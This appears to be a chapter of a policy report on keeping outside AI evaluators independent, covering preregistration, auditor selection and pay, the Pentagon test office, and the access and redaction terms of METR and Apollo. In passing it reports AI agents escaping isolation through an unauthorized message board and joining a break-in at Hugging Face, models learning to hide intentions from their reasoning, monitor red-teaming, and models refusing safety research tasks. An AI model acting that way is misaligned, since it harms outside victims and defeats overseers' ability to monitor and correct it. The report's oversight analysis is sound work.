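*Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a preregistered AI test on a less dangerous subject, a system for generating and revising personalized content. The researchers fixed the dataset, the evaluator, the scoring rules and the stopping point, limited how many times they could modify the system, and kept every failed attempt. They treated the cases they had examined earlier as exploratory. Once they had revealed the formal dataset, they could not tune a later version on it and then present it again as independent evidence.

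Developers have some understandable reasons not to preregister exact decision rules. They release models often, and a badly chosen rule could delay a safe model. Precision may also carry a legal risk. California can fine a large developer for violating its own safety framework, and violations would be easier to prove if the framework contained exact decision rules than if it were vague. Regulators could reduce that disincentive by requiring every large developer to register its decision rules, and by treating a declared and independently approved deviation as compliance.

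## Independence of the evaluator

Preregistration works best when someone outside the company holds the secret tasks, approves changes to the plan and publishes the counts. This helps only if the developer cannot steer that outsider. Legal separation is not enough, because the outsider can still depend on the developer in several ways.

### Five sources of influence

A developer's influence over an evaluator depends largely on who selects the evaluator, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work, who can end the work, and what personal or career ties its staff have to the developer. Any one of these can give the developer influence, even if the evaluator is independent in the other four.

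Imagine ten honest evaluators with no ties to a developer. A public fund pays them, they choose their own tests, and nobody can cancel their contracts. The developer only selects which of them will examine its model. Suppose their estimates of the chance that the model has a dangerous ability follow a bell curve, with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, or about 8%. If the developer must add safeguards at 10%, then about two-thirds of the time at least one of the ten would give an estimate below that threshold. The developer's real advantage would be smaller because it wouldn't know the estimates beforehand, but it could learn from past reports which evaluators tend to be lenient.

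Any one of the other powers can be enough to undermine the evaluator's independence. A developer that sets the scope can leave out the week in which its model misbehaved. A developer that pays the evaluator can hint at a larger contract next year. If the developer can end the work, the evaluator has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Evaluation staff who have friends at the company, or hope to work there, may give it the benefit of the doubt without anyone asking them to.

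### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on these powers comes from an experiment on factory audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that changed this arrangement.

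The old system had many formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and the average price was below the estimated cost of a proper audit. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

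The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed half of the plants in each region under a new system with four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of such a check was 20%.
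4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, as measured by these checks.

With a 20% chance of a check at each plant, an auditor who falsified the readings for ten plants would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of facing at least one check, if the checks were independent.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low ones. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a drop of 23 percentage points. The researchers surveyed both groups of plants about six months after the last audit visit and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The dirtiest plants had cut their emissions the most. They also had the most to fear from accurate reports,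 since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors. This suggests that evaluators who distort their findings under one arrangement may report accurately under another.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped by itself. A reformer who copied only the central pool might not get the same result.

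AI evaluation also differs from pollution testing. A second team can measure the same pollutant at the same place, but two good teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model would deceive its developers. Gujarat's regulator could also fine or close a plant, which gave plants a reason to respond to honest reports. Repeat checks would still work for much of AI testing. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model and publish any differences.

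### The Pentagon's test office

The United States has written one evaluator's independence into law. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees tests of whether new weapons work in combat conditions. The office of Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) says the post was created because of concerns that the military services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed to oversee them. In a letter to the defense secretary, her office (2026) adds that the Senate approved the idea 91 to 5, and cites the M16 rifle's failures in Vietnam among the scandals behind it.

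The president nominates the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation and the Senate confirms the nominee, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress, so the officers responsible for a weapon cannot keep bad news from reaching them. If a report is classified, the director must also give Congress an unclassified version. The office existed in 2002, when Millennium Challenge was held, but it oversees tests of the systems the Pentagon buys, and Millennium Challenge was mainly a test of ideas about how to fight.

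The director still works for the defense secretary, whose department buys the weapons and requests the office's budget. On May 27, 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff in a memorandum titled *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). The memorandum also put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade to perform the director's duties. Quade was the Navy's deputy for testing, and the office oversees the Navy's tests.

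Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Former senior defense officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, that the cuts could get weapons into use faster but might remove critical independent oversight.

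Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. The Washington Times (2025) counted 82 civilians and 12 people in uniform, while the senator's letter cites 126 authorized civilian positions. Unfilled positions probably explain most of the difference.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the results a year later. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The staff who remained had to take on more weapons programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Ending a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff also worried that the military services could avoid some testing by using a faster route for buying weapons. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on that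 route, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173, but its authorized civilian positions fell much faster, so the number of programs per position rose from about two to nearly six. Much of GAO's evidence is statements by the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. But the loss of expertise and the interruption in access to data are fairly concrete harms.

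Hegseth could weaken the office by cutting its staff, without overturning or even disliking any of its findings, because the law protected the office's existence, its duties and its right to report to Congress but did not fix the number of staff. An evaluator with a quarter of its former staff can still report everything it finds, but it will find less. Such a cut is also hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-cutting. Hegseth's reason would have applied whatever the office had found, so it meets the first criterion for a legitimate change to a test. But according to the senator's letter, the department had not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts as of May 2026, so outsiders cannot easily judge the reason.

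Congress has since passed a law requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. The senator argues in the letter that the department is not complying. The law is an improvement, but it lets the secretary judge first how much is enough. Congress could protect the office better by setting its budget at a fixed share of spending on the weapons it oversees. A secretary who wanted a smaller office would then have to persuade Congress to change the formula.

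By July 31, 2026, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website, and the letter asked the department to restore them.

### Minimum conditions for AI evaluators

Outside evaluators of AI have much weaker legal protection. In September 2026, after leading AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

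1. AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and do not make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest.
2. Each company takes in several evaluators with different views and expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
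4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator has funding that would survive them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

These conditions would rule out many of the worst arrangements, but they would still let the company choose its evaluators. The rule on payment is also weaker than it looks. An auditor in Gujarat could have slanted a report in the plant's favor without any agreement tying the fee to the result, because the plant was free to hire someone else. The condition on funding comes closer to solving this problem. The AI Evaluator Forum wants to protect evaluators who choose "reasonable evaluation methods", but its letter leaves open who chooses the questions.

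Some signatories run evaluation groups and would benefit from better access and steadier funding. They would also have to give up other significant business with the companies they evaluate.

### How independent was METR at OpenAI?

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. The table compares their position with those of the Gujarat auditors and the Pentagon's test office.

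| | Gujarat auditors under the new system | Pentagon test office | METR's investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | A random draw | The president and the Senate, or the secretary for a temporary head | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who pays | A central pool | The Defense Department | METR's donors, but OpenAI gave free use of its models |
| Who sets the scope | The state's audit rules | The law and a list of programs | OpenAI set the dates, and the work was limited to seven questions |
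| Who can end or shrink the work | The regulator | The defense secretary can shrink it | OpenAI could withdraw its invitation |
| Personal and career ties | The experiment did not try to remove them | Some staff come from the services | Evaluators and companies share a small professional world |

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits for running AI models. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore describe the attack in detail but could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

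OpenAI did not use its powers to get a flattering report. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. When the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, extending their work from the planned two days to six.

METR wrote in a footnote that it relies on good working relationships with companies, and that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in the future. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. OpenAI's power to end the relationship therefore influenced METR without OpenAI having to make a threat. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which judgment calls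 it would have made differently without these concerns.

METR is most independent in its funding. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from their employees or at their direction. Its donors are mostly foundations and individuals, and the UK's AI Security Institute also funds it. But it uses a large number of free tokens from the companies it evaluates. Without free credits, an outside group would have needed another $400,000 to investigate a single incident in the same way.

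Critics have focused more on METR's personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see existing safety groups as too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This is a good answer about that investigation, but the tie would matter for any later work at OpenAI.

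Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that evaluators should step aside if they or a close relative hold shares in the company. That rule would not necessarily cover a relative's board seat, so it should also include board seats and jobs. Shares can be awkward to get rid of. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, but wrote that OpenAI did not allow employees to donate it directly and offered only occasional chances to sell.

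Critics also mention evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible and has long worried about AI risk. Those ties could make an evaluator too alarmed, while ties to companies could make it too lenient, and these biases may not cancel out. Evaluators who share a social circle may also share blind spots, so hiring several gives less protection than it seems to. Three evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4, independent evaluators.

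METR's authority is limited too. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the group described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and asked people not to call them audits. Its work has since become much more thorough, but METR still cannot demand records or delay a release. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluation, the AI safety community's flagship project, has ended up helping AI corporations. A company can indeed gain credibility from an evaluator that has no power to stop it. But without METR's investigation, the public would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's own account of what its agents did.

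### Pooled fees and licenses

A company can pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay mandatory, sliding-scale fees into a common fund. An administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators, and neither they nor the companies would have a say in governing it. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the repeat tests. The proposal includes much of what the Gujarat experiment tested.

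Other industries show why who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Drug companies in the United States have also paid fees toward the review of their products since 1992, but the Food and Drug Administration does the reviewing, and a company whose drug is rejected cannot take it to a rival regulator.

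Putting company money in a trust solves only part of the problem. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million to cover six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board depends on the company for further funding. A legally required fee would be safer, as long as developers could not set its level and officials could not easily cut it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect the body overseeing evaluators from political shifts and funding restrictions, and what happened to the Pentagon's test office supports their advice.

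Lawmakers have so far done more to license evaluators than to regulate who hires them. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency designate organizations as independent verifiers if they can show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Developers do not have to use a verifier, and those that do can choose and pay their own. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five approved verifiers. Companies can use a pass as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

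Two federal proposals would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department. A separate discussion draft would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct, which would make this kind of retaliation harder. But Curi reports that the White House wants the industry to find ways to police itself.

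Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the state can revoke the licenses of dishonest ones. But the auditors in Gujarat already had certificates they could lose, and 29% of their audits under the old system still contained false reports. Licensing is therefore a poor substitute for changing who selects and pays the evaluator. A government could also revoke the license of an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

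### The shortage of experts

The most practical objection to strict independence is that few people can do these evaluations, and many of them have worked for AI companies or know people who do. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and company staff are well suited to evaluating models. One researcher who recently left Anthropic for METR might be better at spotting weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments than someone who had never worked there.

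Drawing evaluators at random also achieves little if only two or three groups can carry out a certain test, and strict conflict-of-interest rules might exclude all of them. Independent evaluators can lack expertise. The Pentagon's test office kept its legal standing, but some of its staff now oversee weapons they know too little about. An evaluator with no ties to the company but little expertise would probably miss more than a former employee who still has a few friends there.

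The shortage of experts is a good argument against banning everyone with ties, but it does not justify letting the developer choose and pay its evaluator. In Gujarat, the same auditors became more accurate after changes to how they were chosen, paid and checked, although their social circle stayed the same. The natural response is to make those changes first, and to exclude people only for close ties such as shares, a job offer or a relative in a senior position.

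Many evaluators have ties to only one company, so someone who recently left Anthropic could evaluate OpenAI, although evaluating a former employer's rival is not entirely neutral. When an evaluation needs someone with a conflict of interest, that person could explain the system and help run the tests, while colleagues without the conflict set the scope and write the conclusions.

Steady funding for training should also ease the shortage. Part of the common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would pay for training and new evaluators. They also suggest testing evaluators' skills with simulated cases, as forensic laboratories test their staff, and mixing some of these cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which cases are real. The correct result of each simulated case would be known in advance. For example, the case might be a model trained to hide a dangerous ability.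 An evaluator who repeatedly passed such models would be unsuitable, whether the cause was friendship, money or lack of skill.

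## What outside evaluators may see and publish

An evaluator does little for the public if it cannot report what it found, even if it is fully independent of the company. The terms of an outside evaluation have to settle four things. Access is what the evaluator may see and use, such as unreleased models, internal records and conversations with staff. A redaction right lets the company remove information from the report before publication, and a publication veto lets it block the report entirely. A duty to publish requires the evaluator to release its findings, however awkward they are.

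### Why access alone is not enough

METR needed both access and permission to publish to correct Anthropic's account of its survey on Claude Opus 4.6. METR learned in private correspondence that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake nobody could have found by reading Anthropic's risk report. If Anthropic had let METR look but not publish, the company might still have corrected the report, but outsiders would probably not have known why.

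A veto does the most damage when the public does not know that a review is under way. Suppose an evaluator writes favorable reviews of 80% of sound safety arguments and 30% of weak ones, and the company blocks every unfavorable review. A reader starts out thinking an argument is 50% likely to be sound. If a favorable review appears, that probability rises to about 73%, the same as without the veto. If the reader knows about the review and it never appears, the probability falls to 22%, so the company gains little by blocking it. But if companies secretly commission reviews of one argument in ten, a reader who sees no review still puts the probability at about 49%, so a blocked review barely changes the reader's judgment.

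Anthropic held a veto over METR's reviews in the spring of 2026, but it let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way. This was valuable because readers would have noticed if a review never appeared.

### METR's early terms

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic inspected the review before publication and changed nothing. METR understood informally that Anthropic was checking for confidential information, not approving the conclusions.

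METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that it had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability. METR published the list but could not publish the answers. It tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

METR's questions still led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning without giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Giving outside evaluators access can therefore improve a company's own account even when much of the evidence stays private.

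By March 2026 Anthropic had a general veto as well as a redaction right. METR explained in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. Anthropic did not use the veto, although METR criticized its survey and several of its arguments. METR rephrased one minor point that would have revealed too much about how training had changed since the previous model. METR's May review of the section on automated research had the same terms, and Anthropic redacted nothing.

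METR dropped some of its objections for reasons that readers cannot see. For example, it questioned the significance of Opus 4.6 refusing fewer safety research tasks than earlier models, because Anthropic had not explained the cause. Anthropic then explained it privately, and METR dropped the objection. METR labeled such points "resolved by private correspondence", so readers at least know that the objections existed.

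METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this kind of work to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence that METR disclosed.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei wanted every leading AI company to do the same, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would. Both companies also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

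Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Publication matters more for METR than for a bank supervisor. American bank examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, but regulators can order a bank to change its practices. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on persuading the company's leaders or informing the public.

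### The autumn agreements

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on October 15, announced that Anthropic had begun to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. However, it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early discussions with others.

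OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo's terms are the most useful to compare with METR's at Anthropic, because each arrangement puts a team of six inside the company.

| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months |
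| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and a workspace | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Subject | Risk assessments of the company's models | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers |
| Publication | METR will publish its risk assessments | Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations |
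| Redaction | Certain categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Power to block findings | No veto | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation to publish information from staff conversations, unless it can establish the finding independently |

METR's scope at OpenAI is also narrow. Its first assessment covers misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine saved versions of the model, records of its behavior and the company's monitoring data. This should be enough to investigate the run seriously. But if OpenAI had changed a test during another run, METR might have no way to find out.

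Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for the company's own researchers. It plans to publish what it learns, which is different from being obliged to publish a verdict on OpenAI's safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire's help may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as another independent judgment.

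### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's agreements plausibly meet the White House Accord but fall short of Altman's September 12 pledge. OpenAI offered access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen according to what each evaluation needs. With employee-like access, evaluators could look around and decide for themselves what they need. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from it. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

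The criticism of the access is fair. OpenAI may still widen access, since the announcement described a first phase, but the company should say whether its September pledge still stands. If the pledge no longer stands, OpenAI has changed its own standard for outside evaluation, and outsiders noticed only because they remembered the pledge.

"Employee-like" access is a flexible standard, since employees at most companies cannot see everything. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models during its assessment of the company's research. A pledge of such access would be easier to check if it named the records evaluators can open without asking and the people who can refuse a request.

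### Attestation

Apollo's terms limit what it can publish from conversations with staff. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that the company ran a safety test twice and reported only the second result. Apollo could look for the first run in the company's records and publish the finding if it found sufficient evidence there. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest formally that the statement is true. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that it had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the researcher said.

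Attestation has some advantages. Employees can be wrong or speak loosely, so a formal company statement is better evidence than a casual remark. The rule may also make staff more willing to talk. Attestation works well for facts that OpenAI does not mind confirming, such as which version of a monitor was running in August.

Asking a company to attest to a fact works badly when an employee contradicts the company. In 2025, METR planned to compare Anthropic's official answers with those of staff who had not seen them. Apollo could do the same at OpenAI, but if the answers differed and no record showed which was right, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm that its own account was wrong. If only a few people knew the fact, the request for attestation might also reveal who had talked.

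Readers can still learn something from a refusal if Apollo can describe what it asked. Reporting only that OpenAI declined to attest to one statement would be almost useless, but reporting that the statement was about whether OpenAI had repeated a safety test would give readers a good reason to investigate further. Apollo's right to explain how a refusal limits its conclusions could allow it to include this information, but how much readers learn will depend heavily on how much detail Apollo can give.

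### The November assessment

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published on November 5, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This right seems broader than the one in the October announcement. The work began on August 12, two months before the announcement, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference.

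In about a year, METR had gone from reviewing documents to working inside the company, and the veto had disappeared. Over the same period, redactions in METR's own reports went from none to covering most of its best evidence. The public did not necessarily learn less in November, because METR saw much more than before, including material that Anthropic would probably never have shared with an evaluator who could publish all of it. But evaluators with wider access see more secrets that must be removed from their reports, so the terms of redaction matter more as access improves.

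### How a redaction statement works

A redaction statement is an evaluator's account of whether a company removed anything from its report and how much the removal matters. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. METR put this summary at the top of the assessment and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

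A good statement about redactions tells readers how far they can rely on the public text. In the four-company report, METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Lucas Sato of METR gave a similar assurance about the group's evaluation of GPT-5 and listed the redactions: details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Readers can therefore treat the published evidence in both reports as nearly complete, whereas they know not to do so with the November assessment.

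Despite redactions, METR could also publish the important fact in November that Anthropic's private risk report was less certain than the public one about whether its models had crossed a threshold. Brinsa still complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence", which is largely true of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

A redaction statement cannot restore the balance of the evidence. Suppose an evaluator has ten indicators, of which six suggest that a model has crossed a threshold and four suggest that it has not. The company removes five for honest commercial reasons, including four that suggest a crossing. This leaves readers with two indicators for a crossing and three against. If the evaluator concludes that a crossing is plausible, it will seem too alarmed to anyone who judges by the published evidence. This can happen without the company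 intending it, because its most sensitive data may be about its strongest models.

The evaluator could reduce the problem by stating which conclusion each redacted item supported and how strongly. This will not always be possible, because describing some items would reveal the redacted information. METR wrote that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly for this reason. A second evaluator who reads the unredacted text could also say whether the first evaluator's interpretation was reasonable.

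A redaction statement cannot cover evidence that the evaluator never saw. If a company refuses to provide the records of a failed test, it will not need to redact them later. Evaluators should therefore list the requests that the company refused, along with the information it removed.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this information and then share evidence and conclusions on the public's behalf. It described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

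There are serious reasons to limit what outside evaluators publish. A detailed account of how a company's monitors failed could help someone defeat them. Information that speeds up other developers could also make AI more dangerous, if faster progress leaves less time for safety work. And a company that expects an evaluator to publish everything has good reason to show the evaluator less.

METR has often accepted a company's reasons for redacting text after reading the hidden passages. In 2025 it reviewed the redactions Anthropic had made to its own risk report and found them justified. It considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected METR's disagreements with the company. In March 2026 METR examined five more redactions. It thought that publishing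 any of the passages would do Anthropic some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding, although the company could have released part of one with little harm. METR also corrected Anthropic's labels, noting that one passage marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

Evaluators can also leak data. An August 2026 notice in METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents earlier that year. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Even so, a company that shares its most valuable data with several evaluators depends on the security of each one.

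Disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for problems. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR acknowledged this in 2025 and proposed that companies share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This is better than no disclosure because it lets more people check a company's reasoning, but the public cannot notice a changed rule unless one of those people can report it.

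The main weakness of the companies' case is that outsiders can't easily tell commercial reasons for redacting text from safety reasons. Evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research would interest its competitors, but it is also some of the evidence the public most needs. A company should have to give a reason for each redaction, and someone who has read the redacted passage should say publicly whether the reason is good, as METR did in March.

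### The case for public evidence

Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to expect evaluators to verify companies' claims about losing control of AI. Most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing hypotheses about the danger and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

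Cotra expects several benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety methods, which they find legally and socially difficult to share privately. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and would have less reason than company staff to favor speed. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to rely on a friendly evaluator.

The benefit to other companies conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for its November redactions, though less so for some kinds of evidence. A description of how one company detects sabotage would help a rival detect it too, and probably would not help the rival much in training a stronger model. Evidence about what makes a company's research faster is more useful to competitors. Cotra's case is therefore strongest for safeguards, incidents and testing methods, and weaker for the subject of METR's November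 assessment.

Cotra accepts that investigators will not be completely transparent. METR explained its methods in the report on the Hugging Face break-in but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra still thought a careful reader's interpretation of that report was "about as good as mine". Six weeks later, METR could not have said the same about readers of its assessment of Anthropic's research.

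Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses the related problem of making sure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has also stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Six people with access to a company's internal messages may come away with little more than an impression. They produce evidence when they run a test the company could have failed and report it well enough for others to criticize or repeat it.

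OpenAI's narrower agreements are partly defensible. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. They did not need access to the whole company to do this. But a narrow test provides information only about its own subject, and evaluators need wider access to find out whether the company chose that subject because it expected to do well.

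### What a report should contain

Even an accurate report on a test can leave readers unable to tell that someone has rewritten the test. The report needs five things to make rewriting visible.

| Item | What to publish | What readers could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Original criterion | The exact wording before testing began, with its date | The model passed under a different rule from the one announced |
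| Dated changes | Every change to the rules, scoring or criterion, who approved it, and what results they had seen | The change followed a bad result |
| All runs | Every scored attempt, including failed and abandoned ones | The company chose the best of several attempts |
| Exclusions | Every run, task or answer left out, the reason, and the score with and without it | The verdict depends on what someone left out |
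| Dissent | Disagreements among the evaluators and, where possible, among company staff | The decision was closer than the verdict suggests |

Evaluators should apply the same rules to their own reports. METR's updated May review dropped the complaint about the missing survey answer, so readers who saw only its summary could easily have thought Anthropic's presentation was accurate from the start. METR (2026) avoided this by keeping the original review public and listing the differences in an appendix.

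Dissent will be the hardest item to obtain. Evaluators can publish their own disagreements, but they usually learn about disagreements within a company by talking to its staff. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI would have to attest to such a disagreement unless Apollo could establish it another way. Companies could solve this by agreeing in advance that evaluators may report how many staff disagreed and why, without naming them.

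Existing reporting standards cover part of this list. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 to improve how AI developers report dangerous-capability evaluations, starting with chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, developers should explain what a test measures, how they ran and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how the results affected their conclusions. These details help readers judge whether a test was good, but are less helpful for finding out whether it was the test the developer originally planned. A developer could probably describe the final version in full and never mention an earlier one that the model had failed. The proposed Evaluation Cards would help more with this, because they would record whether a test's creators published a dated plan.

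Adding the history of a test to a standard like STREAM would do companies little harm. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a developer raised its failure threshold from two networks to three on March 9, after four runs. Agreements with evaluators should therefore exempt the five items from redaction, except for details that are dangerous in themselves, such as a working attack. The evaluator could leave out such details and still publish the date of the change, who approved it, and the score under the old rule.

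## Testers who report that a test was changed

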